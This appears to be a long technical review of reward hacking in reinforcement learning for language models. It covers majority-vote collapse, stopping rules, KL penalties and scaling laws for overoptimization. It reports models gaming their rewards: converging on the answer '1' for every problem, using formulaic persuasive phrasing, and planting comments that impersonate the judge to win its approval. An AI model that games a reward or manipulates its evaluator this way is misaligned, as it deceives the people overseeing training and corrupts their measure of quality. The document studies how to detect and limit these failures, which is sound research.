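In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without a judge. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Solutions that ended in the most common final answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The average reward for a problem is therefore the share of solutions that give the most common answer. It is 0.44 if 14 of the 32 solutions give that answer and 1 if all 32 do, whether or not the answer is correct.

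The vote is a useful guide at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single answer picked at random. Wrong votes also do less harm than one might expect. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out that each update combines the effects of many prompts, and reports that randomly flipping up to 30% of correct labels left the direction of the update unchanged. Rewards that favored the same kind of response on every prompt did worse. Training on correct answers still gave better final results than training on votes.

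This reward is highest when a model's answers are identical, so the model can maximize it without doing any mathematics by giving the same answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues saw this happen on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems that shares its name with the training algorithm. Accuracy on three held-out competitions roughly doubled and peaked at around 400 to 600 steps. Then accuracy collapsed just as the reward and the KL distance from the starting model jumped. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

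Once all 32 answers agree, the votes no longer change the model, and the reward stays near its maximum. The rule from Wu and colleagues would detect no collapse, because the reward never drops below 80% of its peak. It would select the final checkpoint, a model that answers 1 to everything. The warning in the reward curve is a sudden jump upwards, which a developer looking only for falls would miss or even welcome.

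In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported similar results. When they trained several models on majority votes, the reward spiked and test performance then dropped. One 3-billion-parameter model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining got better.

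In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards that a model generates for itself, including its own confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the decline depended mostly on the starting model, particularly whether its confident answers tended to be right, and less on the training settings.

The number of training problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the slide towards a single answer to links between problems. As training makes the model surer of its answer to one problem, it can also shift its answers to others. The collapse grew with the size of the training set and with the entropy of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only 30 problems and saw no collapse in accuracy, which fits this pattern. A pilot run on a few dozen problems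 may therefore look stable even if the full run will collapse.

### Persuading a judge

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and used the same model as the evaluator. They asked the evaluator whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the log probability that it would answer yes. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a run that used the correct answers. The collapse described in the first section appeared only after much longer training.

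The model's solutions became formulaic. It described its answer as the only logical conclusion, or repeated it over and over. Averaging the evaluations of four different models made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model being trained had found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was a separate model that didn't change during training. The model being trained learned to impersonate it by including comments in its solutions written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of solutions impersonated the judge by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less reliable indicators of whether the answer was right.

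The training reward fell in the run with an answer checker, where the reward was sound, but not in the run with exploitation. A developer who applied the usual rule of stopping at a fall would have gone back to an earlier checkpoint in the first run and kept the final one in the second.

Kenton and colleagues also tried training on a fifth of the problems, and everything happened faster, whereas small training sets seem to prevent collapse when the reward comes from majority votes. They suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one question will usually work on others, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, the model may need only a few exploitable prompts to learn a trick that it then uses everywhere.

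### Debate and the argument for a stable method

Kenton and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. One model first solves the problem and then, as a critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both before voting. If a share *r* of the votes favors the solution, the solver's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so the critic gains by exposing a bad step that the judge would have missed.

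Accuracy on held-out problems reached 0.747 with debate and stayed near that level. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 0.726 and then declined. Training on correct answers gave a peak of 0.773, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

A developer using the judge alone would get 0.726 by stopping at almost exactly the right time. Debate scores about two points higher, and its advantage grows the longer the judge-only run continues past its peak.

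Their argument for debate rests mainly on this second advantage. Without correct answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and may lose a lot of it by training too long. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak is therefore more useful than one that must be stopped at the right time, even if both reach about the same peak.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because a developer also has to know that the method is stable. Debate wasn't stable by default. In early experiments, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the team had to limit critiques to 150 words. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter, and debate took longer to reach its peak. The team then used correct answers to confirm that accuracy held up. In a field without such answers, a developer would have to assume that what worked in mathematics works there too. Kenton and colleagues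 warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

Simpler methods can stabilize training on majority votes. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once, before training, and kept those labels fixed. This made training much more stable, with performance comparable to the ordinary version. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took the votes from a reworded version of each question or from a slowly updated copy of the model. In one comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model, the reworded-question version scored 81.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 79.8% with ordinary majority votes and 82.6% with correct answers as labels. All these methods make it harder for the model to raise its reward by changing its own labels.

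Some methods only slow the decline. Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every step so that no criterion would be a constant target. With about half of the criteria removed, the stronger judge's score on ResearchQA still fell 16.4 points from its peak, to about 53%, compared with a fall of 21.5 points in the ordinary run. The ordinary run had peaked at 67.5%, so a developer with access to the stronger judge would have done far better by stopping that run at about step 200 than by training to the end with the improved reward.

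### How many labels are enough

Shafayat and colleagues found a stopping point by holding out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with correct answers, and using them only to choose a checkpoint. That checkpoint was close to the best one on every other test they tried, because accuracy peaked at almost the same step on all of them. Labeling this many problems may be feasible for a team that can't label thousands for training.

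Whether 174 questions are enough depends on how far true quality falls. With accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±7.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse or the drop of more than 20 points on ResearchQA. It is far too large to detect the 1.5 points that the medical model lost on HealthBench, since a margin of 1.5 points requires about 4,300 questions. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions helps somewhat, because the difficulty of the questions then affects all the scores similarly.

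If experts can produce labels but only at high cost, a small labelled set is usually still possible. Physicians can mark a few hundred medical answers even if they can't mark every output of a training run. A stronger judge can fill the same role, as it did for Yang and colleagues, if the developer has some evidence that its judgements are better.

For other tasks, even experts may struggle to produce a hundred reliable labels. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and questions that depend on values. A developer could label easier versions of these tasks, but accuracy on those may peak at a different time. Exploitation came sooner when the team weakened their judge, so a judge that works well on easy problems but badly on hard ones would probably make accuracy peak later on the easy set. A checkpoint chosen using the easy set would then be too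 late for the hard tasks.

The labels also have to measure the right thing. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's rubric scores favored continued training, but the panel preferred the untrained model when it judged without the rubric. More rubric scores wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Some warning signs need no labels. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, when training was done in rounds, a measure called reward polarization crossed a threshold one full round before performance collapsed. Mahmoud and colleagues found another sign, the self-internalization gap, in the model's own probabilities. These results suggest that Kenton and colleagues overstate the case when they say that a developer without labels cannot find the stopping point. But the teams that found these signs could check them against a separate measure of quality. A developer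 without such a measure must trust that the signs still work.

A developer with a few labels can also use them in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that accuracy remained stable when the evaluator had the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and declined only slightly when it had the answer for 1%. This is a better use of the labels if it prevents the collapse entirely, but the developer still needs some separate labels to check that it does.

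### What an early stop leaves in the model

Even a well-timed stop can leave substantial exploitation in the model. In the medical run with the weak judge, the exploitation rate was already 39% at the first measurement. That run's best checkpoint on HealthBench was from step 200, and roughly 40% or more of the credit newly earned up to then was false. In the science run, the rate started at 63%, so most of the new credit was false from the beginning.

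Early stopping also leaves the flaws in the reward unfixed, which matters if the developer resumes training from the chosen checkpoint or uses the same judge for the next model. In the medical runs, using a stronger judge helped more than stopping at the right time. Stopping at the best checkpoint with the weak judge would have gained about 1.5 points on HealthBench over the last checkpoint tested. The strong judge's best checkpoint scored more than 2.5 points above the weak judge's best.

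## Calculating where true quality peaks

A developer can use labelled questions and strong judges to find where true quality peaked, but only after training past the peak and scoring checkpoints on both sides of it. If true quality followed a predictable curve, the developer could estimate the stopping point in advance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted the first such curves for language models, and most later work on the question builds on their formulas.

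### A gold reward in place of people

Tracking true quality through a whole run would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its score as true quality in their experiments. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

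Treating the gold model's scores as true quality makes it easy to measure, but ignores any difference between those scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble each other, so the results might not apply to human raters.

They optimized against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-*n* sampling, which involves no training. The model writes *n* responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger *n* means stronger optimization against the proxy. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With *n* = 10, the winning response was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With *n* = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single prompt are noisy, and on this one the gold score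 recovered at much larger *n*, but the average gold score over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly.

To put both methods on one scale, they used the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the starting model:

KL = average of log(probability of an output under the new model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The average is over outputs of the new model, and all logarithms here are natural ones. For best-of-*n*, the KL distance is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The formulas use its square root, *d* = √KL:

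reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

*R* is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to measured gold scores, and they differ between the two methods.

Roughly, *a* sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Gao and colleagues link them to different kinds of error. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, some of the optimization would select for lucky noise, so the gold reward would rise less than the proxy score suggests but would never fall. A fall requires errors that get worse as the outputs move away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where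 it helps.

The evidence is better for the best-of-*n* formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms, and it can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. With larger proxies, *b* got smaller, but a single value of *a* fitted the reinforcement learning runs with every proxy size. A larger proxy therefore leaves the early rise much the same and moves the peak later. Changing the size of the trained model barely moved the peak.

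### The peak and the cost of missing it

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is

*R*′(*d*) = *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*

This is zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, so the peak is at

*d*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1)

Putting this back into the formula gives the height of the peak, *R*(*d*\*) = *b d*\*.

With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at about 3.1, when *d*\* ≈ 10.3 and the KL distance is about 106. For a typical response of 200 tokens, this KL distance means that the tokens the trained model writes are about 1.7 times as likely, on geometric average, as they were under the starting model. At twice *d*\*, the gold reward has dropped to about 1.9.

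For best-of-*n*, the peak is at the distance *d*\* = *a*/(2*b*) and its height is *a*²/(4*b*). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives that distance as the maximum gold score.

The formulas also give the stopping regret, which is the true quality lost by taking the chosen checkpoint instead of the best one in the run. A developer who stops at *c* times the peak distance gets a fraction *c*(1 − log *c*) of the peak gain with reinforcement learning and *c*(2 − *c*) with best-of-*n*, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

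| Distance *d*, as a multiple of *d*\* | KL distance, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gain left, reinforcement learning | Gain left, best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 97% | 94% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% | Below zero |

The reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping slightly early or late loses little of the gain. Large errors are worse on the late side. Stopping at half the value of *d* at the peak loses 15% of the gain, while stopping at twice that value loses 39%. In the runs by Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If such a run peaked at step 400, its whole gain would be gone by about step 1,090.

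To use the formula, a developer has to estimate *a* and *b* from early checkpoints with gold scores, and the predicted peak is sensitive to errors in these estimates because of the exponential. If *a* is 1 and the true *b* is 0.3, a developer who estimated *b* as 0.25 would stop at a distance of about 20 and lose 35% of the peak gain. With an estimate of 0.35, the developer would stop at about 6.4 and lose only 8%. In this example, overestimating the proxy's quality therefore loses about four times as much of the peak gain as underestimating it by the same amount.

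The proxy score does not show where true quality peaks. After an early bend, it grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so the training reward would still be rising at *d*\* about as fast as before.

A developer can also move the peak by collecting new comparisons between the current model's outputs and retraining the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that repeating this for *k* equal rounds would add *b d* log *k* to the gold reward at a given distance. By the derivation above, the peak distance and peak height would then be *k* times as large. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to stop holding beyond some number of rounds.

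The exact shape of the curve is less certain than a formula suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They measured true quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in *d*, which has the same form as the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. As the table shows, the two forms are close near the peak but far apart beyond it, so neither can safely be used to estimate how much quality would be lost by stopping late.

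Many of their models with loose limits on KL distance did best after only a quarter of one pass over the data. Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at classifying preference pairs predicted its win rate well, so here too the ordinary training curves would not have shown the peak.

Without assuming a particular formula, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that for best-of-*n* and some similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as pressure on the proxy increases. It can rise or fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

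A softer version of best-of-*n* favors high-scoring responses without always choosing the top one. True reward peaks where the covariance between the proxy's ranking and the true reward is zero among the responses this method selects. Until then, favoring high scores more strongly helps, because the higher-scoring responses in that group still tend to be better. Finding the peak requires true scores for a sample of responses, perhaps from a judge too expensive to use on every response. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about its top 5% of responses, choosing the softness this way gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50.

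The proof covers selection from a fixed model's responses. A training update can also change responses the model has not yet produced, so true quality in a reinforcement learning run could in principle rise and fall more than once.

### A KL penalty compared with early stopping

The distance from the starting model keeps growing unless a KL penalty is subtracted from the reward, as some PPO software does. The penalty makes the distance level off once a further gain in proxy reward no longer exceeds the increase in the penalty.

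Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty strengths and found that models at equal KL distance had about the same gold reward. A penalized run settled at a point on the gold curve that the unpenalized run passed through, so they describe the penalty's effect on gold reward as akin to early stopping. If that holds generally, a penalty achieves no higher true quality than a well-timed stop. It does make the exact stopping step less important, since the model stays near one distance, but the developer still has to choose that distance by setting the penalty's strength.

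At the same KL distance, the penalized runs scored higher on the proxy than the unpenalized runs but no higher on the gold reward. Gao and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that a penalized run takes many more steps to cover the same distance, and the extra steps push it toward outputs that the proxy overrates. A developer who compared the two kinds of run by training reward at the same distance would wrongly conclude that the penalty had produced a better model.

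They also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Later work gives this warning some support. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained chat models of three sizes and used early stopping in every run, based on the win rate during training. If a KL penalty only did what early stopping does, adding one should have made little difference. The table gives the share of test prompts on which a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response.

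| Method, all with early stopping | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The penalty added between 4 and 9 points. The comparison is slightly biased toward the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength at each size, while the unpenalized runs had no equivalent setting to tune. They repeated only the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with different starting models and reward models. Still, the penalized runs did better in every comparison, which is hard to explain if a penalty is only a way of stopping early.

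The paper proposes gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients instead of limiting KL distance. This pushes training toward models whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. Ackermann and colleagues reason that a very sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error, because true quality rarely jumps between two nearly identical responses. They acknowledge that the method could backfire if a proxy had a broad, flat region of wrong scores.

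In another experiment, on summaries scored by a gold reward model, they kept the KL penalty but regularly reset its reference model to the current model. This gave higher gold scores than the ordinary penalty did at any strength. True quality therefore depends on how a model reached a given KL distance as well as on the distance itself, and a value of *d*\* fitted to one training method may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-*n* for the same change in gold reward.

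Whether a penalty helps also depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. When a small language model judged answers to grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with 1.9% accuracy without a penalty and 55.5% with one. When a program checked the answers instead, there was little to exploit, so the penalty mostly hindered learning, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% without it and 44.2% with it.

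In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model did better when the researchers stopped training early, at a warning sign of exploitation, than when they used a KL penalty. Which works better probably depends on how good the stopping signal is and how well the developer has tuned the penalty.

Even a strict limit on KL distance sometimes gives no protection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes an earlier proof about proxies with heavy-tailed scores, meaning that extremely high scores are not rare enough. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward and low true quality at a small KL distance. For example, suppose a fault gives an undeserved score of one million to a response that the starting model writes once in a trillion outputs. A model that wrote it once in a thousand outputs would gain 1,000 points of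 average reward at a KL distance of about 0.02. A judge that scores between 0 and 1 can't cause this problem, but a reward model with no upper limit on its scores might.

### How far the preference data can take a model

A proxy trained on more comparisons should stay accurate for longer. Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher gold rewards, but they couldn't describe this effect as neatly as that of proxy size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a formula from a simplified model of the problem.

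In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction *p* of the responses relevant. The developer has *M* comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget *K*, which is the largest KL distance the model may move. The average gain in true reward is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

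Limiting KL distance limits the gain because selection increases KL distance. Picking the best of *N* responses gives a KL distance of about log *N*, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average. A KL limit of *K* therefore allows a gain of about σ√(2*K*).

The amount of comparison data sets a separate limit. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, and on average at most 2*pM* of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so a developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*, however large the KL budget.

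Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of min(log *M*, *K*), and the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments, log *M* rises from 6.4 to 12.6. If *p* is close to 1, 500 times as much data therefore roughly doubles the budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. A smaller *p* lowers the budget by a fixed amount, but *p* is hard to measure for real prompts, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. If a budget of 8 worked well with 10,000 comparisons,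 the formula would give about 10.3 for 100,000.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For ten versions of the smallest proxy, each trained on a different amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*N* reached. The square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of *M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well here, although the square root's advantage was clearer with larger proxies.

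They enlarged each dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

The fits also concern the height of the peak, while the advice about the budget is based mainly on the theory. The experiments used best-of-*n* and a calculation that reweights sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but none of them involved training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses more KL distance than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so a budget that suits best-of-*n* would probably stop a PPO run much too early.

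### Why quality turns down

The curves show a downturn but not how training produces it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation and uses it to derive a stopping rule. The paper studies small artificial environments with a finite number of states and actions, such as a grid on which an agent moves from square to square.

An agent's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. With two states and two actions, the list has four numbers. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for taking that action in that state and adding up the results gives the agent's expected total reward.

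If we use the frequencies as coordinates, every possible way of behaving is a point in space. Together these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. It has faces because frequencies cannot go below zero, and an agent on a face never takes a certain action. The corners represent agents that always take the same action in the same state.

Each reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which its total reward rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. At 0°, they rank all possible agents in the same order. At 90°, moving in the proxy's direction leaves the true reward unchanged, and at larger angles the same move lowers the true reward.

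Training usually starts somewhere inside the solid and moves roughly in the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90°, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the path reaches a face and can't continue straight, so it follows the face in whichever direction raises the proxy reward fastest. If this new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's direction, true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, though more slowly than before. The path may meet several more faces and turn further from its original direction at each one, so a downturn becomes more likely as training goes on.

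Something similar could happen with a language model whose judge rewards both correctness and detail. At first the model can improve on both. Once it is as correct as it can get, only more detail will raise its score, and eventually the added detail makes the answers worse.

### A stopping rule based on the angle

Let φ be the angle between the direction in which training is currently moving and the proxy's direction. The proxy reward then rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. The developer doesn't know the true reward's direction but believes that it is within θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, it is at an angle of φ + θ from the direction of movement, and the true reward starts to fall once that angle exceeds 90°. The stopping rule is therefore to stop when φ + θ reaches 90°, or equivalently when cos φ falls to sin θ.

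Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first checkpoint from which the next step would satisfy

(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance between the two occupancy measures) < sin θ × ‖projected proxy reward‖

The last term is the length of the proxy's reward vector after removing the part that no change in behavior can affect. It equals the fastest rate at which the proxy reward can rise. This version of the rule comes from a corollary in the paper. The printed pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed, because it would stop training at the start, when the proxy reward is rising fastest.

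If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy reward is rising at less than half its fastest possible rate per unit of movement. The threshold is about 17% of that rate for 10° and 87% for 60°.

The rule is guaranteed to choose the checkpoint with the highest worst-case true reward if the gain per unit of movement never increases during training, which is true when every step follows the steepest path. The worst case is the lowest value under any true reward within θ of the proxy. If the gain per unit sometimes increases, the rule still prevents a downturn but may stop at a worse checkpoint. If the developer has underestimated θ, the rule no longer guarantees protection against a downturn.

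Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grids, random environments and branching trees. They generated a true reward and an unrelated one, then blended them in different proportions to make proxies at a range of known angles to the true reward. Without the rule, true quality rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments, but this never happened with the rule.

Stopping early gave this protection but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the random environments, the average loss was about 10% but the median was close to zero, so a minority of runs lost a lot. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, the average loss was about 44%, and a typical run lost nearly as much.

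The losses are large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within θ would begin to fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. About four in five experiments had no downturn to prevent. Losses were smaller when θ was small, and in some runs with a downturn, stopping early gave a higher true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a downturn is essential.

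The rule would be difficult to apply to a language model. The state is all the text so far and the action is the next token, so the occupancy measure has far too many entries to list. A developer could estimate distances from sampled outputs, but the estimates would be noisy and require a lot of computation. KL distance may not work as a substitute, because the proxy score in the runs by Gao and colleagues grew roughly in proportion to *d*. The proxy gain per unit of *d* would therefore have changed little as the gold reward peaked.

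The developer also needs a value for θ, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from the amount of data behind the proxy or directly from expert judgements. In the simplest case, with a single prompt and a single response, the cosine of θ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across all possible responses, weighted equally. A correlation of 0.9 gives an angle of about 26° and a threshold of 44% of the fastest rate. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives a threshold of 14%. A sample of the starting model's outputs could give a misleadingly high correlation, because exploitation often involves responses that the starting model almost never writes.

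Another option is to build the worst case into the reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive such an objective, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related method that trains a classifier to estimate ratios of occupancy measures and constructs a worst-case reward from the estimates. These methods replace the stopping rule, but the developer still has to assume something about how wrong the proxy might be.

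### Waiting for a fall assumes a perfect proxy

Karwowski and colleagues don't discuss going back to the last checkpoint before the reward falls, but their rule includes it as a special case. When θ is 0, the threshold is also 0, and the rule is to stop just before the proxy reward falls. Setting θ to 0 means trusting the proxy completely. That is reasonable if the proxy ranks every possible model in the same order as the true reward, but such a proxy can't be exploited. If the developer has any doubt about the proxy, θ and the threshold are both above 0, and training should stop while the reward is still rising.

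This conclusion assumes that the developer wants protection against the worst case. A developer who cares more about the average result might reasonably train for longer, since continuing did no harm in most of the experiments. But even without worst-case reasoning, the formula from Gao and colleagues supports stopping early, because the proxy reward is still rising at *d*\*, where the gold reward peaks.

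In the geometric theory, every step of training raises the proxy reward. When the training reward falls in a real run, the cause is something the theory leaves out, such as mismatched software, a length limit or a change in the scoring. There is no general reason to expect such a fall near the point where true quality peaks.

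## Choosing a signal and applying a stopping rule

The training reward often keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so a developer needs another signal to choose a checkpoint. Labelled questions and a second judge can reveal exploitation because they don't share all of the reward's errors. Two newer measures are designed to detect it without labels. A method that only reprocesses the training reward can't detect exploitation, though it may still find a good checkpoint when the reward is sound.

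### A labelled validation set

The most direct signal is accuracy on held-out questions with reliable labels. The developer gives every saved checkpoint the same questions and compares its answers with the labels. With 500 questions and 16 checkpoints, this produces 8,000 answers, about as many as eight of Biddulph and Carroll's training steps. Labelling the questions usually takes more resources than generating the answers.

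*BuggyMLE* (2026) applies one rule of this kind to three runs on machine learning code with deliberately inserted bugs. Each run used a different mix of difficulties, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score at the difficulty the run was meant to improve. This was step 400 for the run on hard tasks, before a late collapse, and step 150 for the run on easy tasks, which left its last 50 steps unused. Using the same rule for every run kept the researchers from favoring one run by choosing its checkpoint differently.

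Validation scores can vary widely between neighboring checkpoints. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to balance on one leg, reports this for success in a simulated balance test. The training reward levelled off and had almost no correlation with success on the test, and the best checkpoint was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. When scores vary this much, it makes sense to retest the top few checkpoints before choosing one, since a single high score may be luck. *What Broke & Why* mentions that the ranking on a 36-question test changed when Verma expanded the test to 500 questions.

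The validation score also has to measure something other than the proxy. *PragReST* (2026), which trains a model to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every step and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a newly generated set of examples, excluding any that appeared in the training data. But the same judge scored accuracy and gave the training reward, so this procedure protects against overfitting and hand-picking but not against exploitation.

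When checkpoints tie, *PragReST* chooses the later one, which it calls more conservative because it has received more of the training signal. If the reward might be exploitable, the earlier checkpoint is safer because it has been trained less on that reward.

Even a held-out measure unrelated to the reward can miss a collapse. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studies agents that learn a model of their environment. The model's validation loss kept improving while the agents' performance collapsed, because the loss measured how well the model predicted recorded data, not how well the agent acted.

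### A second judge

If there is no answer key, a judge not used in training can score the outputs. This can take many model calls. With 300 test prompts, the three-model panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used needed at least 900 calls per checkpoint.

A second judge can't catch errors it shares with the first, and judges seem to share many. In the rubric experiments, the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A judge from another company may well make the same kinds of mistakes.

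Ordinary accuracy tests are also a poor guide to how well a judge holds up under training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical experts on responses from older models, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2, a gap of only four points, although their false credits differed sevenfold. A better test is to have people check the judge's verdicts on outputs from late in training, when the model has had time to find the judge's weaknesses.

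The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as the strong training judge. So when the training judge is already among the best available, a second one may be no more accurate, though it can still help if it makes different errors.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. It compares how the model writes with and without the grading rubric in front of it. During training, the model sees only the user's prompt. To compute the signal, the developer adds the rubric to the prompt and has the current checkpoint write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The same checkpoint then scores those responses twice:

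gap = average of [log-probability per token given the prompt alone − log-probability per token given the prompt and the rubric]

The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more probable under the prompt that produced them. Suppose their tokens have a geometric average probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then log(0.40 ÷ 0.50), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap closer to zero means that the model, without seeing the rubric, writes more like a model that follows it. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates a KL divergence per token.

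This works as a measure of quality only if the responses written with the rubric are good. They were good in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel scored them 0.75 before any reinforcement learning and between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. The model's ordinary responses always scored at least 0.45 lower. Learning to satisfy the rubric therefore moves the model toward a good and fairly stable target, while learning a trick that fools the judge presumably does not.

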